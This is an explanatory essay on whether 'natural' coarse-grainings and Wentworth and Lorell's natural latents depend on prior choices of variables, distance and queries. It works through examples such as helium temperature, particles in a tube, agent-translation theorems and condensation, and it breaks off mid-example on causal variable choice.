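# Hidden choices of variables, distance and queries behind "natural" coarse-grainings

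## What the claim says and the four things it takes as given

Coarse-graining means describing a system by grouping many of its detailed states together and keeping track only of the group. Physicists do it when they give the temperature of a gas instead of the motions of its atoms, and everyone does something similar when they call an object a chair. Some physicists, philosophers and researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend) hold that certain groupings are natural, meaning that they exist in the world and any capable mind would arrive at them. Critics reply that every exact version of this claim needs some starting material, such as a list of basic variables, and that the supposedly natural grouping changes when the starting material does.

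### A gas in a box

A sealed four-litre box of helium at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 10^23 atoms. A microstate of the gas is its complete low-level description, the position and velocity of every atom, which takes six numbers per atom. A macrovariable is a quantity that the microstate determines but that keeps only part of its information. Temperature is a macrovariable because in this gas it depends only on the average kinetic energy of the atoms, and a vast number of microstates have the same average. The coarse-graining is the rule that groups those microstates together.

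Somebody who knows the temperature, the volume and the number of atoms can work out the pressure on the walls and how hard the gas would push a piston, but not where a given atom will be a second from now. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works on formalizing abstraction, explains why with billiard balls in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview. Each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's angle, so thirty collisions multiply a small initial error by about a billion. A helium atom in this box goes through thirty collisions in a few nanoseconds. Collisions conserve the gas's total energy. They also preserve the details of each atom's motion in principle, but nobody can track those details with instruments of finite precision.

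Information theory makes this more exact. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. A fair coin has one bit of entropy and a fair die has about 2.6. The helium has around 22 bits per atom, even for someone who already knows the temperature and pressure. Mutual information is the average number of bits you gain about one variable by learning another. If you roll a die and write down only whether the result was even, the note and the result share one bit. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them doesn't help you guess the other. For example, two neighbours who read the same weather forecast tend to carry umbrellas on the same days, but if you've seen the forecast, one neighbour's umbrella is no further evidence about the other's.

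### The hypothesis and the natural latent

In the interview, Wentworth states the natural abstraction hypothesis in three parts. First, the physical world has a broad class of abstractions (his word for such summaries) on which many different sorts of minds will converge. Second, these are mostly the abstractions that humans already use. Third, they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, because very little of the detail in any one chunk of the universe reaches chunks far away. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked which class of minds he meant, Wentworth answered that his mathematics did not yet cover that.

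In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like this claim has to be true fairly often for science to work the way it does. In the interview, he adds that a baby learns "apple" from one or two examples, despite the enormous number of ways to sort images into apples and non-apples, so the baby must start with a short list of candidate concepts. That seems right, but it is evidence that humans share a short list, and it doesn't show whether the list comes from the world or from the human brain.

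Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define the kind of summary that could do the job. Suppose a system's state comes divided into variables X1, X2, …, Xn. Call such a division a cut. A latent L is a further variable that helps to explain the X's. It is a *natural latent* over that cut if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the X's are independent of each other given L:

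P(X1, …, Xn | L) = P(X1 | L) × … × P(Xn | L)

The other is redundancy, which means that you can read L off from any one of the X's alone:

H(L | Xi) ≤ ε, for every i

Here H(L | Xi) is the average entropy left in L after you have seen Xi, and ε is a small tolerance, zero in the exact case. Mediation also has a tolerance, which for two X's is a cap on the mutual information between them once you know L.

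Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. If L is a complete copy of X1, mediation holds because X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. If L is always the number 7, redundancy holds, but L explains nothing. To meet both conditions, L has to carry everything the X's have in common and leave out anything that even one of them lacks. Any two natural latents over the same cut therefore determine each other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do. Wentworth and Lorell base a theorem about translation between agents on this fact.

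Suppose the box of helium has stood for a day in a room at either 290 or 310 kelvin, and you think the two equally likely. Let X1 be the microstate of a cubic millimetre of gas in one corner, X2 the microstate of a cubic millimetre in the opposite corner, and L the temperature. Each sample has about 2.5 × 10^16 atoms. If you estimate temperature from the average kinetic energy of N atoms, the typical relative error is √(2/(3N)), which here means an error of less than two millionths of a degree. Either sample is enough to tell 290 from 310 kelvin, so H(L | X1) and H(L | X2) are both practically zero, and redundancy holds. Mediation holds too, because once you know the gas is at 310 kelvin, the atoms in one corner are as disordered as that temperature allows, and a full list of the velocities in the other corner wouldn't improve your guesses about them. Each sample contains something like 5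 × 10^17 bits, and the one bit they share is the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the same example without numbers, and assume that the gas is at equilibrium in a fixed container and that the chunks are not too close together. If you heat one end of the box, the corners have different temperatures, so no single number satisfies redundancy. A natural latent need not exist. In the exact case with two variables, there is one only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent once you know that common value. Gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting these conditions, with a thermometer reading as the function.

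The example also depends on your not knowing the temperature beforehand. If you had already read the thermostat, the two corners would be independent without L. So the definition needs a probability distribution over the X's as well as the X's. Filan pressed Wentworth on where such probabilities come from if physics is deterministic. Wentworth answered that instruments have limited precision, so many states of the billiard table look the same to someone with a given ruler and pair of eyes, and chaos then amplifies the differences between those states.

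### Causal graphs and Markov blankets

The definition of a natural latent contains no arrows or distances, but the hypothesis mentions distance. Wentworth derives it from a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which directly influence which. We can draw one for the helium by dividing the box into small cells and time into short ticks. Each cell at each tick gets arrows from itself and its neighbours one tick earlier, since an atom can't get to a distant cell without passing through the cells between.

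A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once you know their values, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. In a chain A → B → C, B is a blanket between A and C. Now suppose either of two switches can light a lamp, and different people flip them at random. The switches are independent, but if you know that the lamp is on and the first switch is off, the second must be on. So a variable's blanket usually has to include its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

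In the box, a shell of cells around one corner, followed through time, is roughly such a blanket. What happens in the corner can affect the far side only through the shell. Wentworth defines "far away" using a series of these blankets, each enclosing the one before, like larger and larger spheres in space and time. He adds that they needn't be spheres, or even surfaces in space. His Telephone theorem concerns what information remains after passing outward through all of them.

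### Where the four choices come in

Besides the probability distribution, four things are needed for temperature to come out as the summary: a cut, a graph, a sense of distance and a query, which is the question the summary has to answer.

*The cut* must be chosen before the definition of a natural latent can be applied. Wentworth and Lorell openly assume that their two agents can agree on some way to break the system up into X's. In his slides Wentworth writes that, empirically, "we can pick the chunks" so that the summaries have few dimensions. The size of the chunks also matters. If each X is one atom, the error formula above gives 82 per cent, or about 245 degrees at room temperature, so redundancy fails badly. A coin of unknown bias behaves the same way. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and calculate that someone who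 has seen one batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the median of the other. With batches of one flip, the same calculation gives 0.92 bits out of a possible one.

*The graph* for the helium joined neighbouring cells because its variables were places in the box. If the variables were instead the strengths of the sound waves that can fill the box, there would be no neighbouring cells to join and the arrows would be different. The graph also depends on the length of the tick, because over a longer tick an influence can cross several cells.

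The claim takes a *distance* as given when it requires the chunks to be well apart. Chunks that touch share more than a temperature, since atoms cross between them and a gust in one soon reaches the other. Temperature is all the information they share only when they are far enough apart for these effects to have died out. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth accepts that blankets drawn outward in different directions may yield different abstractions.

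*The query* is the easiest to overlook. Temperature is an excellent summary if you want to know the pressure. If you want to know where one particular radioactive atom will be in a nanosecond, you need the position and velocity of that atom and of whatever it is about to hit, and the temperature is close to useless. The definition of a natural latent contains a query implicitly, through the mediation condition, which requires L to account for whatever can be predicted about one X from the others. This query doesn't cover questions about the inside of a single X.

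### Two charges that people run together

One might object that the summary depends on a choice, since changing the cut or any of the other inputs gives a different macrovariable, or none. One might also object that the choice depends on the observer, so that it would change with the sensors, goals or favoured description of whoever makes the summary even if the gas stayed the same. People often argue for the first objection and then assume the second, which does not follow from it.

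You have to choose an axis before you can give the latitude of Lima, and a starting meridian before you can give its longitude. The Earth's rotation supplies the axis, so an astronomer on another planet who watched the Earth turn could find the same two poles. Nothing about the Earth supplies the starting meridian. Greenwich is a convention that delegates to a conference in Washington chose in 1884, and it remains a convention even though nearly every map now uses it.

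If temperature disappears under some other cut, it depends on a choice of cut, as latitude depends on a choice of axis. A defender can concede this and look for something in the gas that singles out one cut, as the Earth's rotation singles out an axis. Wentworth proposes locality, since in a universe with a light-speed limit things act directly only on what is near them, regardless of who is looking. To establish that temperature depends on the observer, the critic then has to show either that locality doesn't determine the cut or that the choice depends on some sensor or purpose.

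The verdict could easily differ from one input to the next. Physical interactions might determine the graph, for instance, but not the query. The query is about the radioactive atom because somebody cares about that atom, and a different person with the same box might not. Once the query is chosen, though, facts about the gas determine which macrovariable answers it best.

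## How a change of coordinates changes the summary

The definition of a natural latent applies only once somebody has chosen the variables X1, …, Xn. In 2023 three alignment researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, listed this among the gaps in Wentworth's programme. Wentworth had by then tried several ways of defining a natural abstraction, and they pointed out that each one starts from a system already divided into variables. One version requires a summary to make the variables independent. Another defines the summary as the information that survives far away, so the variables must also form a chain. A third redraws one variable at a time and looks for what stays fixed, which requires a prior decision about what counts as one variable.

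They accepted that this would matter little if every reasonable cut gave the same answer. But they objected that quite ordinary changes of description give different answers, even with only two particles.

### Two particles in a tube

Suppose a narrow tube runs from −1 to 1, with a partition at 0. It contains two particles, both on the same side S, and you think left and right are equally likely. Given S, their positions X1 and X2 are independent and uniform, on [−1, 0] if S is left and on [0, 1] if S is right.

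S is an exact natural latent over X1 and X2. You can determine the side from either position alone, so H(S | X1) = H(S | X2) = 0 and redundancy holds. Mediation holds too, because if you know that both particles are on the right, learning that one is at 0.3 doesn't help you guess where the other is. S is the one bit of information that the two positions share.

Now describe the same particles by U = X1 + X2 and V = X1 − X2. If the particles have equal masses, U is twice the position of their centre of mass, and V is the separation between them. The new description loses nothing, since you can recover X1 as (U + V)/2 and X2 as (U − V)/2. The sign of U still gives the side. But a separation of 0.4 is exactly as likely on the left as on the right, and so is every other separation:

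H(S | U) = 0, H(S | V) = 1 bit

Redundancy requires both of these to be near zero. Here it fails by a full bit, the largest possible failure, because S contains only one bit.

No other variable takes over as an exact natural latent for U and V, even though they share about 0.44 bits of information. They share it because the particles must be close together when the centre of mass is close to the partition or to an end of the tube. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post that connects natural latents to older information theory, describes a test that goes back to Gács and Körner in 1973. Each possible value of either variable is drawn as a dot, and two dots are joined if those values can occur together. Anything you can compute with certainty from either variable alone must have the same value throughout a connected piece of the drawing. The drawing for X1 and X2 has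 two pieces, one for each side, but the drawing for U and V has only one, because a separation of 0.1 can occur with the centre of mass on either side. The only thing that U and V both determine is therefore a constant, which can't explain the 0.44 bits.

A little noise can destroy an exact latent, but the example also works with approximate ones. Suppose that one time in a hundred somebody moves the second particle to a random side. The two pieces of the drawing for X1 and X2 then join up, and by the post's figures the exactly shared information drops from one bit to zero, although the mutual information only drops to 0.955 bits. Wentworth and Lorell allow a tolerance ε, and the side of the first particle is still a natural latent over the positions if you accept an error of 0.05 bits. Over U and V the error is still more than 0.99 bits, so a small tolerance handles the noise but does not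 reconcile the two descriptions.

### Turning the axes of a bell curve

The same thing happens with smoother variables. Let X1 and X2 be readings from two nearby weather stations, scaled so that each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that jointly they are Gaussian with correlation ρ = 0.9. Their mutual information is

I(X1; X2) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) ≈ 1.20 bits

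If you plot many pairs of readings, they form a long thin cloud along the diagonal. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (X1 + X2)/√2 and (X1 − X2)/√2. Their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, and their covariance is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new coordinates share no information. Every jointly Gaussian distribution has axes along which the coordinates are independent.

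The errors are a misleading guide to which axes to use. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from the same series of posts, works out how good a latent L over two correlated Gaussians can be. It measures the redundancy error by how much the second variable would add to your knowledge of L once you had seen the first. If L has to explain the whole correlation, this error is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for each variable, or 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9. If L can leave some of the correlation unexplained, the mediation and redundancy errors can both be kept to about 0.18 bits, but no lower. Along the rotated axes, L can be a constant and both errors are exactly zero. Choosing the cut with the smallest errors would therefore favour cuts into unrelated parts, where the natural latent has no error but carries no information.

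### Copying, merging and regrouping

Changing the number of variables and what goes into each can also change the summary, even without mixing coordinates.

Suppose there are two separate tubes. Particles 1 and 2 are always on the same side of the first tube, particles 3 and 4 are always on the same side of the second, and the two sides are independent. If you group the particles by tube, into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the chunks share no information. If you group them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}, each chunk has a particle from each tube and reveals both sides, so there is a natural latent of two bits. If you treat the four particles as four variables, there is no natural latent, because mediation requires L to include both sides and no single particle reveals both.

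Copying variables can change which summaries count as natural latents under one version of the definition. In an earlier post, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, Wentworth and Lorell distinguish strong redundancy, in which any single variable gives about as much information about L as all of them together, from the weak redundancy they had used before, in which you can leave out any one variable and still know about as much about L. Suppose the system is two independent coin flips and you list each flip twice. You can drop any one entry and still know both flips, so under weak redundancy the complete record of the system is a natural latent, which defeats the purpose of a summary. Strong redundancy rules this out because a copy of the first flip gives no information about the second.

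The strong form requires big enough chunks. Suppose you roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. You learn very little about the bias from one roll, so the bias isn't a natural latent over single rolls in the strong sense. The post therefore groups the rolls into two halves of 500, either of which gives a fairly precise estimate. Regrouping also tightens the error bound. In the general theorem of *Natural Latents The Math*, another of the pair's posts, the bound grows with the number of variables. With two halves you can use the two-variable version, where the bound is twice the sum of the errors in the starting conditions.

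There is a limit to how much grouping can do. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* considers the simplest case, with two outcomes and one unknown probability. If you have seen one half of the data, the other half doubles your sample, which halves the variance of your estimate, and halving a variance is worth half a bit. That is true however long the runs are. An ordinary die has five free probabilities, so by the same reasoning the other half would add about 2.5 bits. (The median of a batch of coin flips escapes this limit, because it only asks which way the coin leans.)

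The die is still a fairly good case for Wentworth's side. Any split of the rolls into two long runs gives the same latent, the bias, and the choice of split only affects the size of the error.

Dogs are a harder case. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work objected that you can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, since an atom in the same state could be in a cat or an elephant. "This is a dog" is therefore not redundant over atoms, though it might be over chunks that each contain some DNA. One of the pair agreed and called this an active topic for them, adding that weak redundancy doesn't help much because you can lose far more than one atom and still recognize the dog. They would like a condition such as being able to recognize the dog from most random samples of 2 per cent of its atoms, but the obvious way to formalize this fails on specially constructed codes.

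Splitting the variables differently can also make a natural latent appear. In the comments on *Natural Latents The Math*, one reader imagines taking a doughnut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same proportion of big doughnuts, but only two have the same proportion of vanilla ones. A second reader suggests splitting each doughnut into a size and a flavour, which gives a natural latent over the sizes. But the same reader points out that in practice almost everything correlates slightly with everything else. With enough freedom to split, you could find something shared by a heap of car tyres, hydrogen atoms and philosophy papers, so the method wouldn't be much use for identifying abstractions.

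### The reply from locality

Wentworth replied to Chan, Lang and Jenner that the local, causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of spacetime that are far apart. You can still describe each patch however you like, but he argued that this freedom doesn't affect the abstractions.

Reversible changes of coordinates within a single patch don't affect which summaries work. Suppose X1′ is a reversible re-description of X1 alone, such as the position in feet or the cube of the position. X1 and X1′ determine each other, so H(L | X1′) = H(L | X1), and independence given L doesn't change either. This holds even for drastic re-descriptions. Suppose each weather station records a long list of Gaussian readings. Canonical correlation analysis, which the *Introduction* to the Gaussian series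 relies on, rotates each station's list separately until every entry correlates with at most one entry at the other station. The new lists may look nothing like the originals, but the stations share exactly as many bits as before. The 45-degree turn destroyed the shared information because it mixed one station's reading with the other's.

The other half of the reply, that nobody should mix distant patches, doesn't follow from the definition. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, but they say their mathematics doesn't require it. So locality is an extra assumption about which ways of splitting the system into X1 and X2 to allow.

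Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it very reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, although the centre of mass depends on every particle. Wentworth must therefore mean something narrower by "reasonable" than any description physicists might want to use. The hydrogen atom supports Jenner's point. The force between the electron and the proton depends only on their separation, so the motion of the centre of mass and the motion of the separation don't affect each other. Textbooks solve the atom in those coordinates because the equations are simplest in them, even though locality favours one position for each particle.

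Jenner also doubted that you can allow local changes and forbid global ones, because many overlapping local changes add up to a global change. For example, if 1,000 particles in a row have positions X1 to X1000, you can replace X2 by X1 + X2, then X3 by the new X2 plus X3, and so on down the row. Each step is reversible and involves only two neighbours. After 999 steps the last variable is the sum of all 1,000 positions, which is the centre of mass apart from a constant factor.

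One could repair the reply by limiting how far a re-description may move information, for example to ten places along the row. If the chunks are a million places long and far apart, such a re-description only blurs their edges, and you can still read anything you could read before from a chunk's interior. That is probably enough for large systems, but it doesn't help with the two particles in the tube, where a chunk has no interior. The limit is also a distance, so defending the cut now depends on a notion of near and far.

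Locality also leaves the size of the patches open. In the single-tube example, the variables could be places instead of particles. If you cut the tube at the partition, each half contains either both particles or neither, so you can infer the side from either half, and S is again an exact natural latent. If you cut it into twenty equal cells, most cells are empty whichever side the particles are on, and seeing one cell still leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty about S. Both cuts are local, but only the first makes S an exact natural latent. A commenter on *Natural Latents The Math* also expects the causal structure of the world to supply the chunks, as "voxels" of spacetime. The commenter grants that the voxels can be made coarser or finer, but thinks that locality settles most of what matters.

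Temperature survives a change of coordinates much better than the side of the tube does. In helium at equilibrium, the velocity components of the atoms are independent Gaussians with the same variance, which is fixed by the temperature. If you rotate the whole list of velocities, each new variable mixes atoms from all over the box, but the new variables are still independent Gaussians with that variance. Any large batch of them therefore gives the temperature as precisely as a cubic millimetre of gas does. The rotation that ruined the other examples does not affect this one because the velocities share a spread, whereas the particles in the tube shared a direction.

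Other changes of coordinates do remove the summary. For example, the velocities can be described by their total kinetic energy and the ratios between them. The ratios have the same distribution at 290 kelvin as at 310, so they carry no information about the temperature, and redundancy fails by the full bit, as it did for U and V. Total energy is as legitimate a variable as the centre of mass, and physicists use it all the time. The objection to this split is that the total belongs to no particular place in the box, which is a good reason to reject it only if physics itself supplies the places.

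## What two agents must share for their concepts to match

Someone who believes in natural summaries could accept that no description of the gas is uniquely correct and still claim that everyone's descriptions translate into one another, as Wentworth and Lorell do in *Natural Latents*. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can make exactly the same predictions while having completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can still be sure that her concept is a function of whatever concept another agent uses, so that anyone who knows his concept could work out hers.

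### A mediator determines anything redundant

Their Theorem 1 concerns two latents over the same variables X1 and X2. It states that if one latent, M, satisfies mediation and the other, R, satisfies redundancy, then M determines R.

Given M, X1 and X2 are independent, so the R you compute from X1 is independent of the R you compute from X2. But the two values are always equal. If R had an even chance of being 0 or 1 given M, they would differ half the time. So R can have only one value for each value of M.

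When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

The first term on the right is the mediation error and the other two are the redundancy errors. Someone who knows M can learn about R from X1 in two ways. X1 may carry information about X2 that M lacks, which the first term limits, or information about R that X2 doesn't provide, which the last term limits. The middle term limits the uncertainty about R that remains once X1 is known.

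Wentworth and Lorell test this on the coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. M is the bias, which mediates exactly. R is the median of the first batch, which tells you whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines the median, and the second leaves the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it mentioned earlier. As a sanity check, they note that 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The median is therefore seriously uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of a half, which has a prior probability of 6 per cent, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

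Their theorem uses the larger redundancy error for both batches, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately tightens the guarantee to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.041 bits. The theorem doesn't guarantee the reverse, and the median doesn't determine the bias. If heads came up more often, the bias could be anything from about a half to one.

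### Alice and Bob

Theorem 2 applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they agree on the split into X1 and X2, that they assign the same probability to every combination of their values, and that each agent's latent mediates between the two variables. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

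The "if" half is Theorem 1, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redundant variable. For the "only if" half, Bob can always use X1 as his latent, since a copy of X1 mediates. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The result is interesting only if Alice's latent also mediates, since otherwise she could pick a constant, which is a function of everything.

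The assumptions are weaker than they look. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything other than X1 and X2, and they never compare latents. Each latent only has to mediate between X1 and X2 under its owner's model.

The conclusion is also fairly weak. Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's, and he may have no separate concept that corresponds to hers. If he describes a gas by the full microstate of one corner, the temperature follows from his description, but he might never have thought to calculate it. If he stored that microstate in encrypted form, Alice's temperature would still be a function of his latent, but it might take years to compute. Wentworth and Lorell grant that two speakers would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Bob's latent is also a function of Alice's only if his is natural too.

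### When Bob cuts the system differently

In the tube from the previous section, the side S is a natural latent over the two positions X1 and X2, but not over their sum U and difference V. Suppose Alice describes the tube by the positions and Bob by the sum and difference. They agree on the probability of every arrangement of the particles.

Bob needs a latent that mediates between U and V, and he may use V itself, by the argument about copies. But V carries no information about the side, so it leaves Alice's one-bit latent completely undetermined.

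Theorem 1 doesn't apply because V fails to mediate between the positions. If you know that the separation is 0.4, either position gives you the other exactly. Bob's latent only has to account for all the dependence between his own variables, and it does. There is no exact guarantee in the other direction either. Since U and V have no exact natural latent, no mediating latent that Bob could choose over them comes with an exact guarantee, even for a partner who shares his cut.

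Sharing a cut is enough for the guarantee, but not necessary. Suppose Bob's variables are Y1 and Y2 and his latent mediates between them. By Theorem 1, his latent determines anything that can be read off Y1 alone and also off Y2 alone. So Alice's concept translates as long as it is redundant over Bob's parts, whatever parts she used to find it. Temperature meets this condition for many cuts. If Alice compares two corners of the helium and Bob compares two other corners, or two large batches of rotated velocities, his latent still has to determine the temperature. But his latent need not determine the temperature if he cuts the gas into its total kinetic energy and the ratios between velocities.

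Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and name those latents. The parts could even be a system's state now and its state much later, if something persists while the rest gets scrambled. In a box with a sealed partition, for example, the number of atoms on each side persists. This is sensible advice, but more than one cut can work, and the latent can depend on the cut, as it did with the four particles in two tubes. The theorem does not rank the cuts, so it is compatible with the objection that concepts depend on which one is chosen.

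### When the agents only nearly agree

Real agents never assign exactly the same probabilities. In discussion of the paper, one of its two authors acknowledged that the theorems don't always hold when agents only approximately agree about the observables. A version that uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities apparently handles approximate agreement better.

Two agents who make almost the same forecasts can still have latents that don't match when rare events carry a lot of detail. Suppose two detectors normally report nothing, but in an alarm each prints 10,000 random bits, unrelated to the other's. Alice thinks an alarm happens one day in ten million and Bob thinks one day in a thousand, so their forecasts for any particular day differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Alice's latent is a copy of the first printout. It mediates exactly, and by her probabilities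 the second printout leaves only 0.001 bits of it uncertain on average, so she considers it very nearly natural. Bob's latent records only whether there was an alarm. If Bob is right about how often alarms happen, his latent leaves an average of 10 bits of Alice's undetermined.

If Alice's probabilities are accurate, a lemma in the paper's appendix implies that Bob's errors raise the bound by at most the average number of extra bits per observation he would need to encode the data with his probabilities instead of hers. So Alice can rely on a translation only as far as she trusts her own model of rare cases.

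### A proof withdrawn and replaced

The redundancy condition in these theorems requires each variable alone to nearly determine the latent. The exact bias of a coin fails this condition, because no finite batch of flips determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser, *stochastic* condition, under which X2 need only add almost nothing about the latent once you know X1, and the reverse. A reader illustrated it with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both happen at about the same threshold, once you've seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, though you still don't know the exact temperature.

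Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but they don't give Bob the guarantee. If L is a stochastic natural latent, so is L together with the result of a coin that Alice tossed in private, and Bob can't determine from his latent how the coin landed. The mirror example also has a strict, or *deterministic*, natural latent, which is whether the temperature is above the threshold. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists to within some error, a deterministic one exists to within a comparable error.

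They posted a proof in August 2025, under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". It changed a stochastic latent into a deterministic one in a series of steps, each supposed to increase the error only modestly. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. With Lorell's help, they built cases in which one step increased the error without limit, and the original pair withdrew the proof. This doesn't affect Theorems 1 and 2, because they use the strict condition throughout.

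Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. They searched numerically for cases in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one, and the largest ratio of total errors they trusted was about 1.82. Most of that search covered variables with only two or three values, so the result was encouraging but not conclusive.

In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof, produced with large language models and checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. Another researcher, who had written out the conjecture independently, confirmed that the proof also settles his version. It shows that the deterministic errors add up to at most 1,771 times the stochastic ones, and later proofs have lowered the factor to 96. Even 96 is too large for most uses. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the deterministic errors are guaranteed only to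 total at most 0.96 bits, which is almost worthless for a concept that contains one bit. If the true factor is near 2, as the numerical searches suggest, that limit would be about 0.02 bits.

### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat, another alignment researcher, published a rival theory called condensation, which handles many concepts at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list, and clerks answer from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. For each visitor, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Material that helps answer two questions belongs in a shared notebook, because otherwise the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both.

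In *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words on that topic, such as cat or dog. Each word on its own contains two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. If you store the three words separately, answering a question about the first two requires reading four bits, although together they contain only three. If you store the topic once, tagged with all three words, and each remaining choice under its own word, every question requires reading exactly as many bits as its answer contains. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. If you tag the topic with only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and some questions again require reading more bits than their answers contain.

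The agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same variables. For any group of these variables, the concepts tagged with all the variables in the group, with or without further tags, together carry the same information in both condensations, although each may divide it up differently. Condensations that are close to perfect approximately agree. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, calls the general version the objectivity theorem.

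Condensation handles some cases that a single natural latent cannot. In the four-particle example, it tags the side of the first tube with particles 1 and 2 and the side of the second with particles 3 and 4, and nobody has to decide beforehand how to pair them. But in a perfect condensation, you must be able to read each concept off any one of the variables it is tagged with. This is the redundancy condition again, so "this is a dog" still fails when the variables are atoms. With only two variables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does, so the tube has a perfect condensation over the positions but not over their sum and difference.

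The theorem takes the list of variables as given. Demski reports that Eisenstat deliberately avoided calling them observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski would rather treat the variables as questions somebody wants answered, which makes the choice of variables a choice of queries. When a perfect condensation exists, one scheme is best for every combination of questions, so the result depends on which questions are on the list but not on how often each is asked. Demski also finds the rules for storing and retrieving information hard to justify except by the results they give. If questions were only ever asked one at a time, the most efficient system would store the answer to each separately, with no shared concepts.

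Demski says that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, and expects agents to have much in common without there being one correct way to represent the world. Demski replies that the mathematics of Eisenstat's own theory, condensation, does determine a correct set of concepts, up to translation, wherever its conditions hold. Both can be right, because the set is correct relative to a list of variables that the theory doesn't supply.

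Kirchner had to choose variables when he scored features taken from small language models. He used word positions, and notes that another choice, such as grammatical units, would give different concepts. On the opening words of children's stories, which often begin "once upon a time", some features saved bits by capturing what the positions had in common. On twelve-word windows taken at random from web pages, none of his methods beat storing each word separately by more than about 0.1 bits. He blames the choice of positions, since the third word of a random window has no particular role, and thinks grammatical units might do better. He hasn't yet tested whether two schemes with good scores end up with the same concepts.

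## Choosing the variables of a causal model

A causal graph depends on the choice of variables, though it may look safer than a summary because anyone can check its arrows by experiment. If turning a dial warms the room and warming the room doesn't turn the dial, the arrow runs from dial to room. But you can only draw arrows between variables you have already chosen. To experiment on one of them, you have to change it while leaving the others alone, and what counts as leaving the others alone depends on which variables you chose.

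### Raising total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol mainly in two forms, LDL and HDL. According to the textbook account, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. A researcher who doesn't know this might measure only total cholesterol and ask whether raising it causes heart disease.

As a toy model, let a person's heart risk score be LDL minus HDL, and take a patient with 120 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, who scores 70. If you raise total cholesterol (LDL plus HDL) by 20 units, the score rises to 90 if you add only LDL, drops to 50 if you add only HDL, and stays at 70 if you add ten of each. So "raise total cholesterol by 20" could mean any of these changes, and its effect on the heart depends on which one you make.

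Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, philosophers who work on causal inference, called such manipulations ambiguous in 2004. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a clinical trial in which one diet keeps total cholesterol high and another keeps it at a medium level, and the medium group develops 20 per cent less heart disease. Even with perfect randomization and no chance error, this isn't the effect of total cholesterol, because a third diet could reach the same medium level with a different mixture and produce a different result. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, adds that nothing in a randomized experiment warns you that your variable has this defect. (Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so the biology is shakier than the example suggests. The logic only needs the two components to have different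 effects.)

Adding a second variable to the list and holding it fixed may not settle what "change the total" means, because there may be several candidates for that variable. Spirtes uses two unrelated switches, each on or off, and a variable C that records whether they differ. If you list C with the first switch, changing C alone means flipping the second. If you list C with the second switch, it means flipping the first. By symmetry, neither choice is more natural than the other.

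### One room, three graphs

Total cholesterol is ambiguous because it leaves out information. A change of variables can alter the arrows in a causal model even when it loses no information.

Take a heater with a dial. Let A be the dial setting and B the room temperature, both in degrees. The dial stays where you leave it, and one tick later the room reaches the dial setting plus a fixed error e, say one degree:

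A[t] = A[t−1]
B[t] = A[t−1] + e

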